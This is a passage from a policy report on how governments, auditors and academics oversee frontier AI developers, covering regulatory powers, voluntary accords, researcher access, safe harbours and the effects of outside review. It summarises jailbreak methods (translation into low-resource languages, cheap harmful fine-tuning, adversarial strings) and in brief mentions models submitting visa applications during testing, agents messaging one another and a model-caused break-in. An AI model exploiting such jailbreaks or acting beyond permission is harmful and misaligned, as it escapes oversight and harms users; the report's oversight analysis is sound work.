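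| Body | Power to demand information | Penalty for false answers | Classified knowledge | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | None | None specific to AI | Yes | It can only advise |
| US federal testers | None over frontier models as such | The general law against lying to federal officials | Yes | None over releases under the order of June 2026 |
| European Commission | Documents and access to models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Little of its own | It can require safeguards or a withdrawal from the EU market |
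| California | Set reports, but not access to models | Up to $1 million per violation | Little | The attorney general can seek penalties in court |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Set reports, but not access to models | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Little | The attorney general can seek penalties in court |

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers but no intelligence service, because national security is the responsibility of member states. Britain and the United States have intelligence services, but their AI testers rely on developers to invite them.

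### Britain's institute

Parliament has not given the AI Security Institute the power to demand a model, a document or an interview, so Anthropic broke no British law when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access.

The institute's advantage is its access to sensitive information. It tries to base its tests on risk models, which set out step by step how somebody could use AI to cause a particular harm. Writing one often requires highly sensitive information about the methods and the people who might use them. If intelligence officers knew at which step earlier attempts to make a certain weapon had failed, the institute could test whether an AI model helps with that step. A private assessor without that information might spend its two weeks on steps that had never been the obstacle.

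The institute also aims to define in advance which results would cross a threshold, so that there is less room to explain away a bad one. It starts with quick automated tests and moves on to slower ones if the results are worrying or surprising. This saves time, but the institute acknowledges that nobody knows how often a quick test misses a danger that a slower one would have found.

The institute publishes more than its American counterpart now does. It lets anyone use its testing software, Inspect, and publishes a Frontier AI Trends Report and results for some individual models. Its first published results, in 2024, covered four large language models and identified them only by colour. The institute describes itself as both an independent check on companies' claims and a "constructive partner" to the companies, a role it can hardly avoid while it needs their consent.

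### The American centre and the June order

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center's agreements with developers, beginning with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, are voluntary.

The federal government once required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. President Biden imposed this requirement by order in October 2023, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes how Trump brought back a similar review in June 2026 but made it voluntary.

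Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly bars its use to create a licensing or approval requirement.

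The review has two gaps that a developer's full cooperation would not close. The tests measure only a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so the review would not cover a model that was unusually helpful to bioweapon makers but mediocre at hacking. The 30-day window is also counted back from a model's release to partners, although staff may start using the model much earlier. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for about six weeks when the company announced it, so a 30-day window would have opened nearly two weeks after internal use began.

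A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that voluntary review may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that declines risks its reputation and the attention of national security officials. A developer that takes part also has to answer carefully, since knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime even when answering was optional. METR cannot create either incentive. But informal pressure has no fixed limits, and officials can use it for purposes other than safety.

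### Who directs the American testers

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. According to the story, a new director was hired and fired within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute was filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

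The reported arrangement fits an earlier Reuters article, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Citing the news site The Information, it reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials to help run the centre.

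Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, since people are more likely to act on reports that reach the president, but the assessor is less likely to be able to publish one the president dislikes. The former officials described a change in who reports to whom, and did not say that anyone had changed a finding. But as long as CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders couldn't tell if someone did.

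### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord pledging to use outside auditors. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, its main elements are internal controls that monitor what the companies' models can do and whether they behave as intended, staff with enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems, independent assessment, and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a means of enforcing it.

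The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump created to coordinate AI policy. The December list names SpaceX, which owns xAI.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
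| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Oddly, that deadline is a month before the one for the standards the auditor would presumably audit against. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes those standards as "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own.

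The dates do make the accord easier to check. In January, a journalist can ask six companies to name their auditors, and a company without one will have broken a specific promise. US consumer law may offer a stronger check, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers about their practices. But Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

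The task force has so far relied on warnings. Its leaders told AI companies in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. It did plan a system for developers to alert the government to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It has until about mid-February to decide how the government should handle the technology.

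### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

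The Commission can request documents and information from the developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if an official panel of scientists warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It can also require the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to fine developers, including for refusing access or giving incomplete or misleading information.

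The duty to bring in outsiders comes from a code of practice, published in July 2025, that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. They may also go without one if they searched early and found nobody qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

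The exception for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one is reasonable while so few groups can do the work, but it lets the company judge who is qualified. A developer that offered a low fee and a week's access might get no good applicants. The Commission could challenge such a search, and the threat of a fine gives the company a reason to document it.

The Commission negotiated its best-known access to a frontier model. On 1 June 2026 it confirmed that Anthropic had agreed to let it use Mythos, two months before it could have fined the company for refusing. The approaching deadline may have encouraged Anthropic to agree. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the Commission has used its powers since then, because the Act lets it request information without announcing it and requires officials to protect the trade secrets they receive.

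The Act may also miss some of the most dangerous models. It mainly covers models that companies offer on the European market, and it is debatable how far it applies to a model used only inside a company, like the one that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and describe in their release reports how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

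The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The prohibition is not limited to public statements, so it might well cover a false answer on METR's checklist. A developer that redacts one of the published documents must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years. Voluntary agreements with assessors rarely require as much.

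Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can report a catastrophic danger to the authorities without retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. Employees in other roles have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's staff had raised concerns about security months before the Hugging Face incident, and that managers ignored them.

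New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it is close to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It adds no whistleblower protections to those in New York's general labour law. Neither state requires developers to give outside assessors access.

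Both laws have powerful opponents. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and members of Congress have tried several times to override them. Duball described Congress as still at an impasse in late September.

The penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million, or 3%. If the company expected a one in ten chance of being caught in a lie, the expected fine would be at most $100,000 in California and $60 million in the EU. The California law probably deters more through embarrassment and employees' complaints than through its fines.

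### Whether compulsion solves the problem

People who distrust voluntary assessment often conclude that governments should compel developers to cooperate. Compulsion would prevent developers from refusing or withdrawing access, as they have been able to do under almost every arrangement so far, but officials would still need to know what to ask for.

Officials who use legal powers to demand information have to name what they want. When the Commission requests information under the AI Act, it must specify what it requires and why. In June 2026, officials could not have demanded OpenAI's records of agents leaving one another messages unless they already suspected the messages existed. A request for "everything relevant to safety" would be too vague to enforce, or would produce more documents than anyone could read.

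Legislators can address this with a standing duty to report, which requires the company to recognise the problem and come forward. How much the duty helps depends on how the law defines a reportable incident. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and models that deceive their developer in ways that show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that the messages in May fell outside this definition, and might even have argued the same about the break-in, which injured nobody. Aviation offers a better model. American pilots can report near misses confidentially and usually avoid a penalty for unintentional violations. The reporting system that the Super Intelligence Force is planning could work this way if it covers warning signs as well as completed attacks.

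Lawsuits are another way to get information from developers, since plaintiffs can usually demand internal documents and question employees under oath. OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face incident. If it goes ahead, the plaintiffs' lawyers could seek the May and June records, which OpenAI did not ask METR and Redwood to investigate. But the lawyers would be looking for evidence of liability, and a judge might keep what they found confidential.

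### Officials who cannot interpret the answers

Officials may have the right to inspect a developer and still not understand what they find. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. METR attracted commitments worth about seven times CAISSI's annual budget in six months. Even OpenAI, which CAISSI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Trump has said that outsiders find it very hard to get into these models because they are so complex.

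This is a good argument against giving new powers to CAISSI as it stands, but a weak one against compulsion in general. Britain built a capable institute within a few years by paying for it. A regulator also does not need to have all the technical skill itself. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, so a nonprofit's researchers could work with a regulator's authority. They would not need the developer's goodwill, and the developer could not end their investigation. This arrangement could make METR much less dependent on the companies it assesses, if the Commission pays enough and chooses people without ties to the developer.

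### Governments with something to gain

A government may want a favourable finding as much as the developer does. Trump's June order lists America's "global AI dominance" among its purposes and promises not to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. The officials who judge whether a model is dangerous therefore serve an administration that has publicly committed to the industry's success. Armed forces and ministries are also customers for these models. Britain wants to use AI in its public services while its institute tests models from the companies that would supply it.

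Governments can also be rivals, so more state involvement can reduce the total amount of scrutiny. The White House, for example, used its influence to delay a second assessment when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until Americans had tested them. Officials may have had sound security reasons for the request.

The United States has dealt with such a conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress moved regulation to a separate agency in the 1970s. Legislators could likewise give AI testers a fixed budget, a director whom ministers cannot easily dismiss, and a duty to publish. Having several governments test the same models would also help, because they are unlikely to share all their interests. Washington, for example, may want an American developer to succeed more than Brussels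 does. This protection depends on how much access each government gets, so the reported withdrawal of the White House's request mattered to people outside Britain.

### Official secrecy

The public may learn less from a government assessor than from METR. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the administration had finished the voluntary testing framework required by the June order but would not reveal its contents. The administration had classified the tests and thresholds. The framework itself was unclassified, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

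Classifying the tests is defensible because developers could train their models on published questions, and the questions might reveal weaknesses the government knows about. These reasons don't justify hiding the procedure, such as who decides, how long they have, and what happens if a model crosses the threshold. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition from the left and the right that wants the framework published. Stan also notes that the preview largely left out developers of open-source models, who may have to satisfy rules that only their largest competitors have read.

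Secrecy does the least harm where the officials who hold a finding can act on it. If the Commission privately made a developer fix a dangerous model before release, the public would be safer even if the finding were never published. The American arrangement is weaker because the testers cannot block a release under the June order and, at present, cannot tell the public when they think one should be blocked. They have to persuade someone else in government to put pressure on the company. California takes a middle course. It exempts incident reports from its public records law, but from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

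The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's most consequential outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same warning applies to a government's verdict on a model. A developer could truthfully announce that federal experts had tested its new model, and customers might take this as approval even if the experts had objected. The government could prevent this misunderstanding without revealing secrets by publishing which version it tested, for how long, with what access, and whether it had asked for changes that the developer refused.

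## What academics can do with and without permission

Unlike government testers, university researchers rarely see unreleased models or classified accounts of threats, but they can usually publish whatever they find, along with their methods, so that others can repeat the work. Those without early access to a model also don't risk losing it by criticising the company.

Universities cover far more subjects than any one assessor. Anderljung and colleagues argue that no single team could have all the expertise needed to scrutinize a general-purpose model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, add that outsiders bring different methods and so find blind spots. Besides early access and security clearance, academics mostly lack computing power and speed. A paper can take a year to write and publish, by which time the developer has often replaced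 the model it describes.

### Research with the developer's permission

The researcher access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly offer free use of models that anyone can pay to use. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes grants of up to $1,000 in credits that last a year. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes grants, normally of the same size, for safety research on topics the company considers a high priority. Researchers in both programmes must still follow the company's usage policy.

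A thousand dollars pays for many thousands of short questions, but not for much testing of AI agents. A single attempt at a simulated cyberattack, using the largest token budget that Britain's institute used, would use up the whole grant at $10 per million tokens. OpenAI is more generous to academics who use its models for other research. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) describes a plan to give them free access to advanced features as part of a $250 million initiative. This may help their research a great deal, but the program isn't meant to support testing of ChatGPT itself.

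The developer chooses who gets the credits. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, does not reply to people it turns down, and reserves the right to reject anyone for any reason. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it rejects critics more often than supporters. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helps. That evidence is anecdotal, but Anthropic has a written rule that researchers who need an exemption from its usage policy must already be working closely with an Anthropic employee, who can then request one internally.

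Developers also pay outsiders to find flaws, usually on narrower terms. In July, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). It had opened a broader safety bounty in March (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has one programme for jailbreaks, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, and another for ordinary security flaws, whose rules it last revised in May.

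| Programme | What it covers | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks of its biology safeguards | OpenAI selects the participants, who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account bans | Jailbreaks are out of scope |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that get past its classifiers | Anthropic has to accept the participant |
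| Anthropic's security bounty | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks are out of scope, and researchers may not disclose a flaw until Anthropic confirms in writing |

Companies have good reason to pay to hear about a dangerous jailbreak before criminals do. But a non-disclosure agreement can also keep the discovery out of the scientific literature, so other researchers don't learn how weak the developer's safeguards were.

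Few academics get deeper access. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine developers, found that OpenAI and Anthropic reserve deep access for a few testing partners. It found no grant programme for outside safety research at Meta or xAI. The most promising entry is a Google DeepMind fund of $5 million to $15 million a year whose recipients "may receive access" to models and research infrastructure, although the index's source for this is a third-party website. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund that Britain's institute created for independent alignment research. This arrangement at least puts another organisation between the developer and the researchers.

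### Findings from ordinary accounts

Academics can learn a good deal without asking anyone. Two experiments from 2023 produced figures that OpenAI had not published about its own models.

Yong, Menghini and Bach at Brown University needed only an account and a free tool, Google Translate, to test how GPT-4 handles harmful requests in other languages. They translated 520 such requests into a dozen languages and sent them to the model. In English, GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of them. When an attacker could try each request in four languages with little presence online, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, at least one version succeeded for 79% of the requests.

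Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They then gave the model a separate set of harmful instructions. It responded harmfully to about 89% of them, up from about 2% before the training. Training on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened the safeguards, though less, so a customer could weaken them by accident.

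These numbers describe models that OpenAI has since replaced, so they don't show how current ones perform. The weaknesses behind them remain relevant. An assessor who tests refusals only in English, or who tests a model but not the fine-tuned versions customers can make, may still miss most of the problem.

Academics can also study what companies publish and what goes wrong in public. For its index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts, most of them professors, to grade developers on 37 indicators, using public documents, incident reports and a questionnaire. No company scored above C+. The three companies that failed, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were among the four that had not answered the questionnaire. Some of those grades may therefore reflect missing answers as much as bad practice. AI Lab Watch had the same difficulty with Google's security.

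### How terms of service deter testing

A developer's terms of service usually forbid customers to jailbreak a model or ask it for harmful material, but safety researchers often have to do these things. The developer can respond by closing the account or suing. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. Co-author Reid Southen, an artist, had shown with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or refund, at a cost of hundreds of dollars. It also blocked the credit cards and email addresses of people it had banned.

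An academic who loses an account may also lose the means to do unrelated work. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose tamer topics for this reason, or showed their results only to friends. This deterrent is real, but nobody has measured it. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with such research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up on the idea. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

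Automatic enforcement can affect careful researchers the most. Anthropic acts when the share of an organisation's prompts that break its policy exceeds a threshold. Nearly every prompt in an experiment like the one at Brown would count as a violation, whereas a criminal could hide a few harmful requests among hundreds of ordinary ones.

Developers also change their usage rules. Kimmins (2026) reported in October, in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, that Anthropic's new usage policy targets people who repeatedly abuse Claude. A psychologist who wanted to study how the model behaves under sustained hostility might reasonably worry about losing access.

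Lawsuits are less likely than bans but more frightening. In the United States, a developer might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

### The safe harbour proposal

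Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who research its models in good faith, and would waive any terms of service that forbid the work. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, restore any it had suspended by mistake, and let independent people review applications and appeals. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

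Criminals might claim to be researchers, so the proposal bases protection on conduct, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak would not qualify. This works well for lawsuits, where there is time to look into what happened, but less well for account bans, because a developer has to decide at once whether to keep answering questions about a pathogen, and an impostor can ask the same questions as a scientist. Longpre and colleagues therefore also suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, much as the University of Michigan has done for access to Meta's social media data. Some vetting of this kind seems unavoidable for the most dangerous subjects.

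None of the seven developers in the 2024 assessment offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI has come closest since. After seeing a draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, and the July 2024 text of its Bugcrowd bounty policy promised protection for research on "model issues". These commitments cover much of the legal protection in the proposal. As for technical protection, OpenAI still tells researchers who think it banned them by mistake to appeal through its help centre.

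Anthropic has changed its policy less. The safe harbour in its security bounty applies only if a researcher acted in good faith in Anthropic's "sole determination", the kind of wording criticised in the 2024 proposal. The programme also excludes jailbreaks.

In January, HackerOne (2026), which hosts Anthropic's bounties, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any developer can adopt. It commits the developer to exempt good-faith research from its terms of service, bring no legal action, and vouch for the researcher if someone else sues. The statement does not mention restoring suspended accounts, though the exemption would remove the usual reason for suspending them. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne told CyberScoop, in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, that the US Justice Department's 2022 policy against prosecuting good-faith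 security researchers does not necessarily cover all AI research. In May, the entry for this safe harbour in Anthropic's HackerOne record was blank, which suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic had not adopted it.

### Where to report a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal by a team from Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions. It calls for a standard report form, legal protection for the people who file it, and a centre that would pass reports on and track how developers respond. The centre matters because models built in similar ways often share flaws, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

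In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. They also found little evidence that developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors. Their own tool has six required questions and can send one report to many developers, databases and security agencies.

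OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the tool's design, and several of the organisations that helped have committed to connect their systems to it. This is the closest the 2025 proposal has come to adoption. Security researchers have tried early versions on real flaws, but nobody has yet shown that the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Models that anyone can download

Academics can avoid most of these obstacles by studying models whose weights anyone can download. No company can suspend a copy that runs on a university's machines, and researchers can examine its activations, retrain it or remove its safeguards. DeepSeek publishes snapshots from the middle of training, which outside assessors of closed models seldom see. Developers keep some control through licences. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for instance, ended a user's rights if they brought certain intellectual property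 lawsuits involving the model's outputs.

By December 2026, the best of these models had come within roughly three months of the best closed models on public sale. An academic can therefore examine the inner workings of something close to what the leading companies sold that autumn, if the university can afford the hardware to run it.

Work on downloadable models can also expose flaws in closed ones. In 2023, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University used the gradients of small downloadable models to find strings of text that defeated their safeguards, then tried the same strings on commercial models. The strings worked on nearly nine in ten harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and about half of those to GPT-4, but only about 2% of those to Claude 2. The researchers could not have predicted these differences from the downloadable models alone, so they had to test each closed model through accounts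 that its developer could shut down.

Academics are also further behind than the three-month gap suggests. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the public heard of it. With a similar delay today, the best downloadable model would be about four and a half months behind the one a leading developer's staff were using.

Weights also contain no record of how a company behaves. The Future of Life Institute says Mistral's downloadable models give researchers "de facto deep access", but it found no public plan for how Mistral monitors its own use of AI.

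### Testing methods or certifying models

All this suggests that academics are better placed to test methods than to certify particular models. A certificate has to cover the exact version on sale, including its filters, and somebody has to renew it whenever the developer changes something. An academic with an ordinary account may not notice the change.

Researchers can, however, test assessment methods by building cases where they know the answer. Suppose a university team trains 100 copies of an open model, hides a dangerous ability in half of them, and gives them all to assessors who don't know which are which. If the assessors clear five of the 50 dangerous copies, their method misses 10% of dangers of that kind. The invented example of 1,000 models assumed such a figure, and assessors of real frontier models rarely have one. The result would apply imperfectly to frontier models, because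 a planted ability may be easier to find than one that arose in training, and a frontier model may hide it better. But it would give readers some idea of how often reports that find no danger are wrong.

The view underestimates academics in one respect. Even when they could not have certified that a safeguard works, they can refute that claim with one reproducible failure, like those the team at Brown found.

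## Whether outside review changes what developers do

An outside assessor can prove a developer wrong by showing a reproducible failure, but the developer still decides what to do about it, and may carry on as planned even when the assessment is accurate and well informed. To find out whether outside review matters in practice, one has to decide what would count as a change and then determine whether the review caused it.

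### A scale of effects

The effects of a review range from a corrected sentence to a disaster that never happens.

| Effect | What would show it | Why it may be smaller than it looks |
|---|---|---|
| The developer corrects a document or a test | A revised risk report, or a new test at the assessor's request | The conclusion and the decision may stay the same |
| The developer repairs a safeguard | An attack that used to work now fails | A slightly different attack may still work |
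| The developer changes or delays a release | A later date, fewer customers or a different version | The company may have been running late anyway |
| Harm falls | Fewer or less serious incidents than there would have been | Serious incidents are rare, so a quiet year may be luck |

Effects near the top of the table are the easiest to document, and those near the bottom matter most to people outside the company. The order is only a rough guide to value, because fixing a filter that keeps millions of users from getting instructions for a weapon may prevent more harm than delaying a launch by a week.

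### What the developer would have done anyway

The effect of a review is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done without the review, which nobody can observe. Developers test their own models, so their staff may already have found the flaw an assessor reports, and may even have been fixing it. Both sides also have a reason to credit the review, because doing so makes the assessor look useful and the developer responsive.

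A review often only makes a change happen sooner. Suppose an assessor reports a jailbreak and the developer fixes it the next day. If the developer's own staff would have found it a month later, the review prevented about a month of exposure, but it was worth far more if a criminal would have found the jailbreak first.

Counting visible changes can also understate what review achieves. A developer that expects a review may run an extra test, soften a claim or drop a risky plan beforehand. The assessor then finds little to correct, even though the prospect of review had a large effect.

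A change is easiest to attribute to outside review when the developer had looked for the problem and missed it, and when the correction was unwelcome. METR's 2025 question about pressure on Claude's chain of thought meets both conditions, but it led only to a correction to a document.

### The survey behind a "very low" risk

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research was very low. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

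METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged this survey evidence inadequate. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. The survey's title and introduction presented it as a way to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge people towards reassuring answers. METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own experiments with software developers.

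Five of the 16 employees initially chose an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the other 11. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, though nothing in them suggested that Anthropic had pressured anyone strongly.

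METR expected Anthropic to make two revisions in response. Anthropic would state in the report that one person had not directly answered, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, because leaving it out slightly overstated the result. METR wrote a second version of its review that assumed these changes and still listed four significant criticisms and three minor ones. One significant criticism was that AI could dramatically speed up research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

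METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports since its release that the model had automated any important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report.

This was a sensible way to reach a conclusion, but it depended on the review coming late. METR formally began work on 6 March, when Opus 4.6 was already on sale, and published in May. A reviewer working before the release could not have cited months of uneventful public use. METR says that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have classed some of the problems as critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough. The review would therefore have been harsher when it could still have affected the release. In its March review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6,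 METR likewise wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

The review's influence on Anthropic's next report is less clear. METR had recommended earlier indicators of progress, such as how efficiently the company's methods turned computing power into better models. In August, Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up its research, which was closer to what METR wanted. But Anthropic might well have made this change on its own, because it had already been watching for signs of acceleration in February and its older tests were becoming useless.

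### METR's advice on gpt-oss

METR advised OpenAI on its worst-case tests of gpt-oss before the release, when OpenAI could still act on the advice. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and called six highly urgent.

| Type of recommendation | Highly urgent ones followed | All followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's full abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
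| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI counted nine as adopted, perhaps because it included one that METR considered only partly addressed.

Some of the changes were substantial. METR was particularly interested in ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one. After METR asked for further checks, OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version of the test, because an earlier version had overestimated performance. It also trained its worst-case model on procedures with deliberate errors, so that the model had practised the skill before the test.

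OpenAI did not fully follow one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for when a model counts as highly dangerous. It first described a "holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had registered thresholds for biological and chemical risk internally in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders could see that the tests had improved, but not what result would have changed OpenAI's decision.

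The terms of the review also made a larger effect unlikely. OpenAI asked for improvements to its tests that it could make within 14 business days. An earlier version of its guidelines had also invited advice on safeguards, but the final version did not. METR did not examine whether OpenAI should release the model's weights.

OpenAI states in its paper on the experiments, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), that the findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss, so METR's advice improved the evidence for the release. Good evidence should support releasing safe models as well as stopping dangerous ones, so a count of stopped releases would miss part of what reviewers do.

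### Repairs after government tests

Government testers have prompted some of the clearest fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that British and American testers had found several ways around its safeguards. It said one of these, a universal jailbreak, led it to restructure the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

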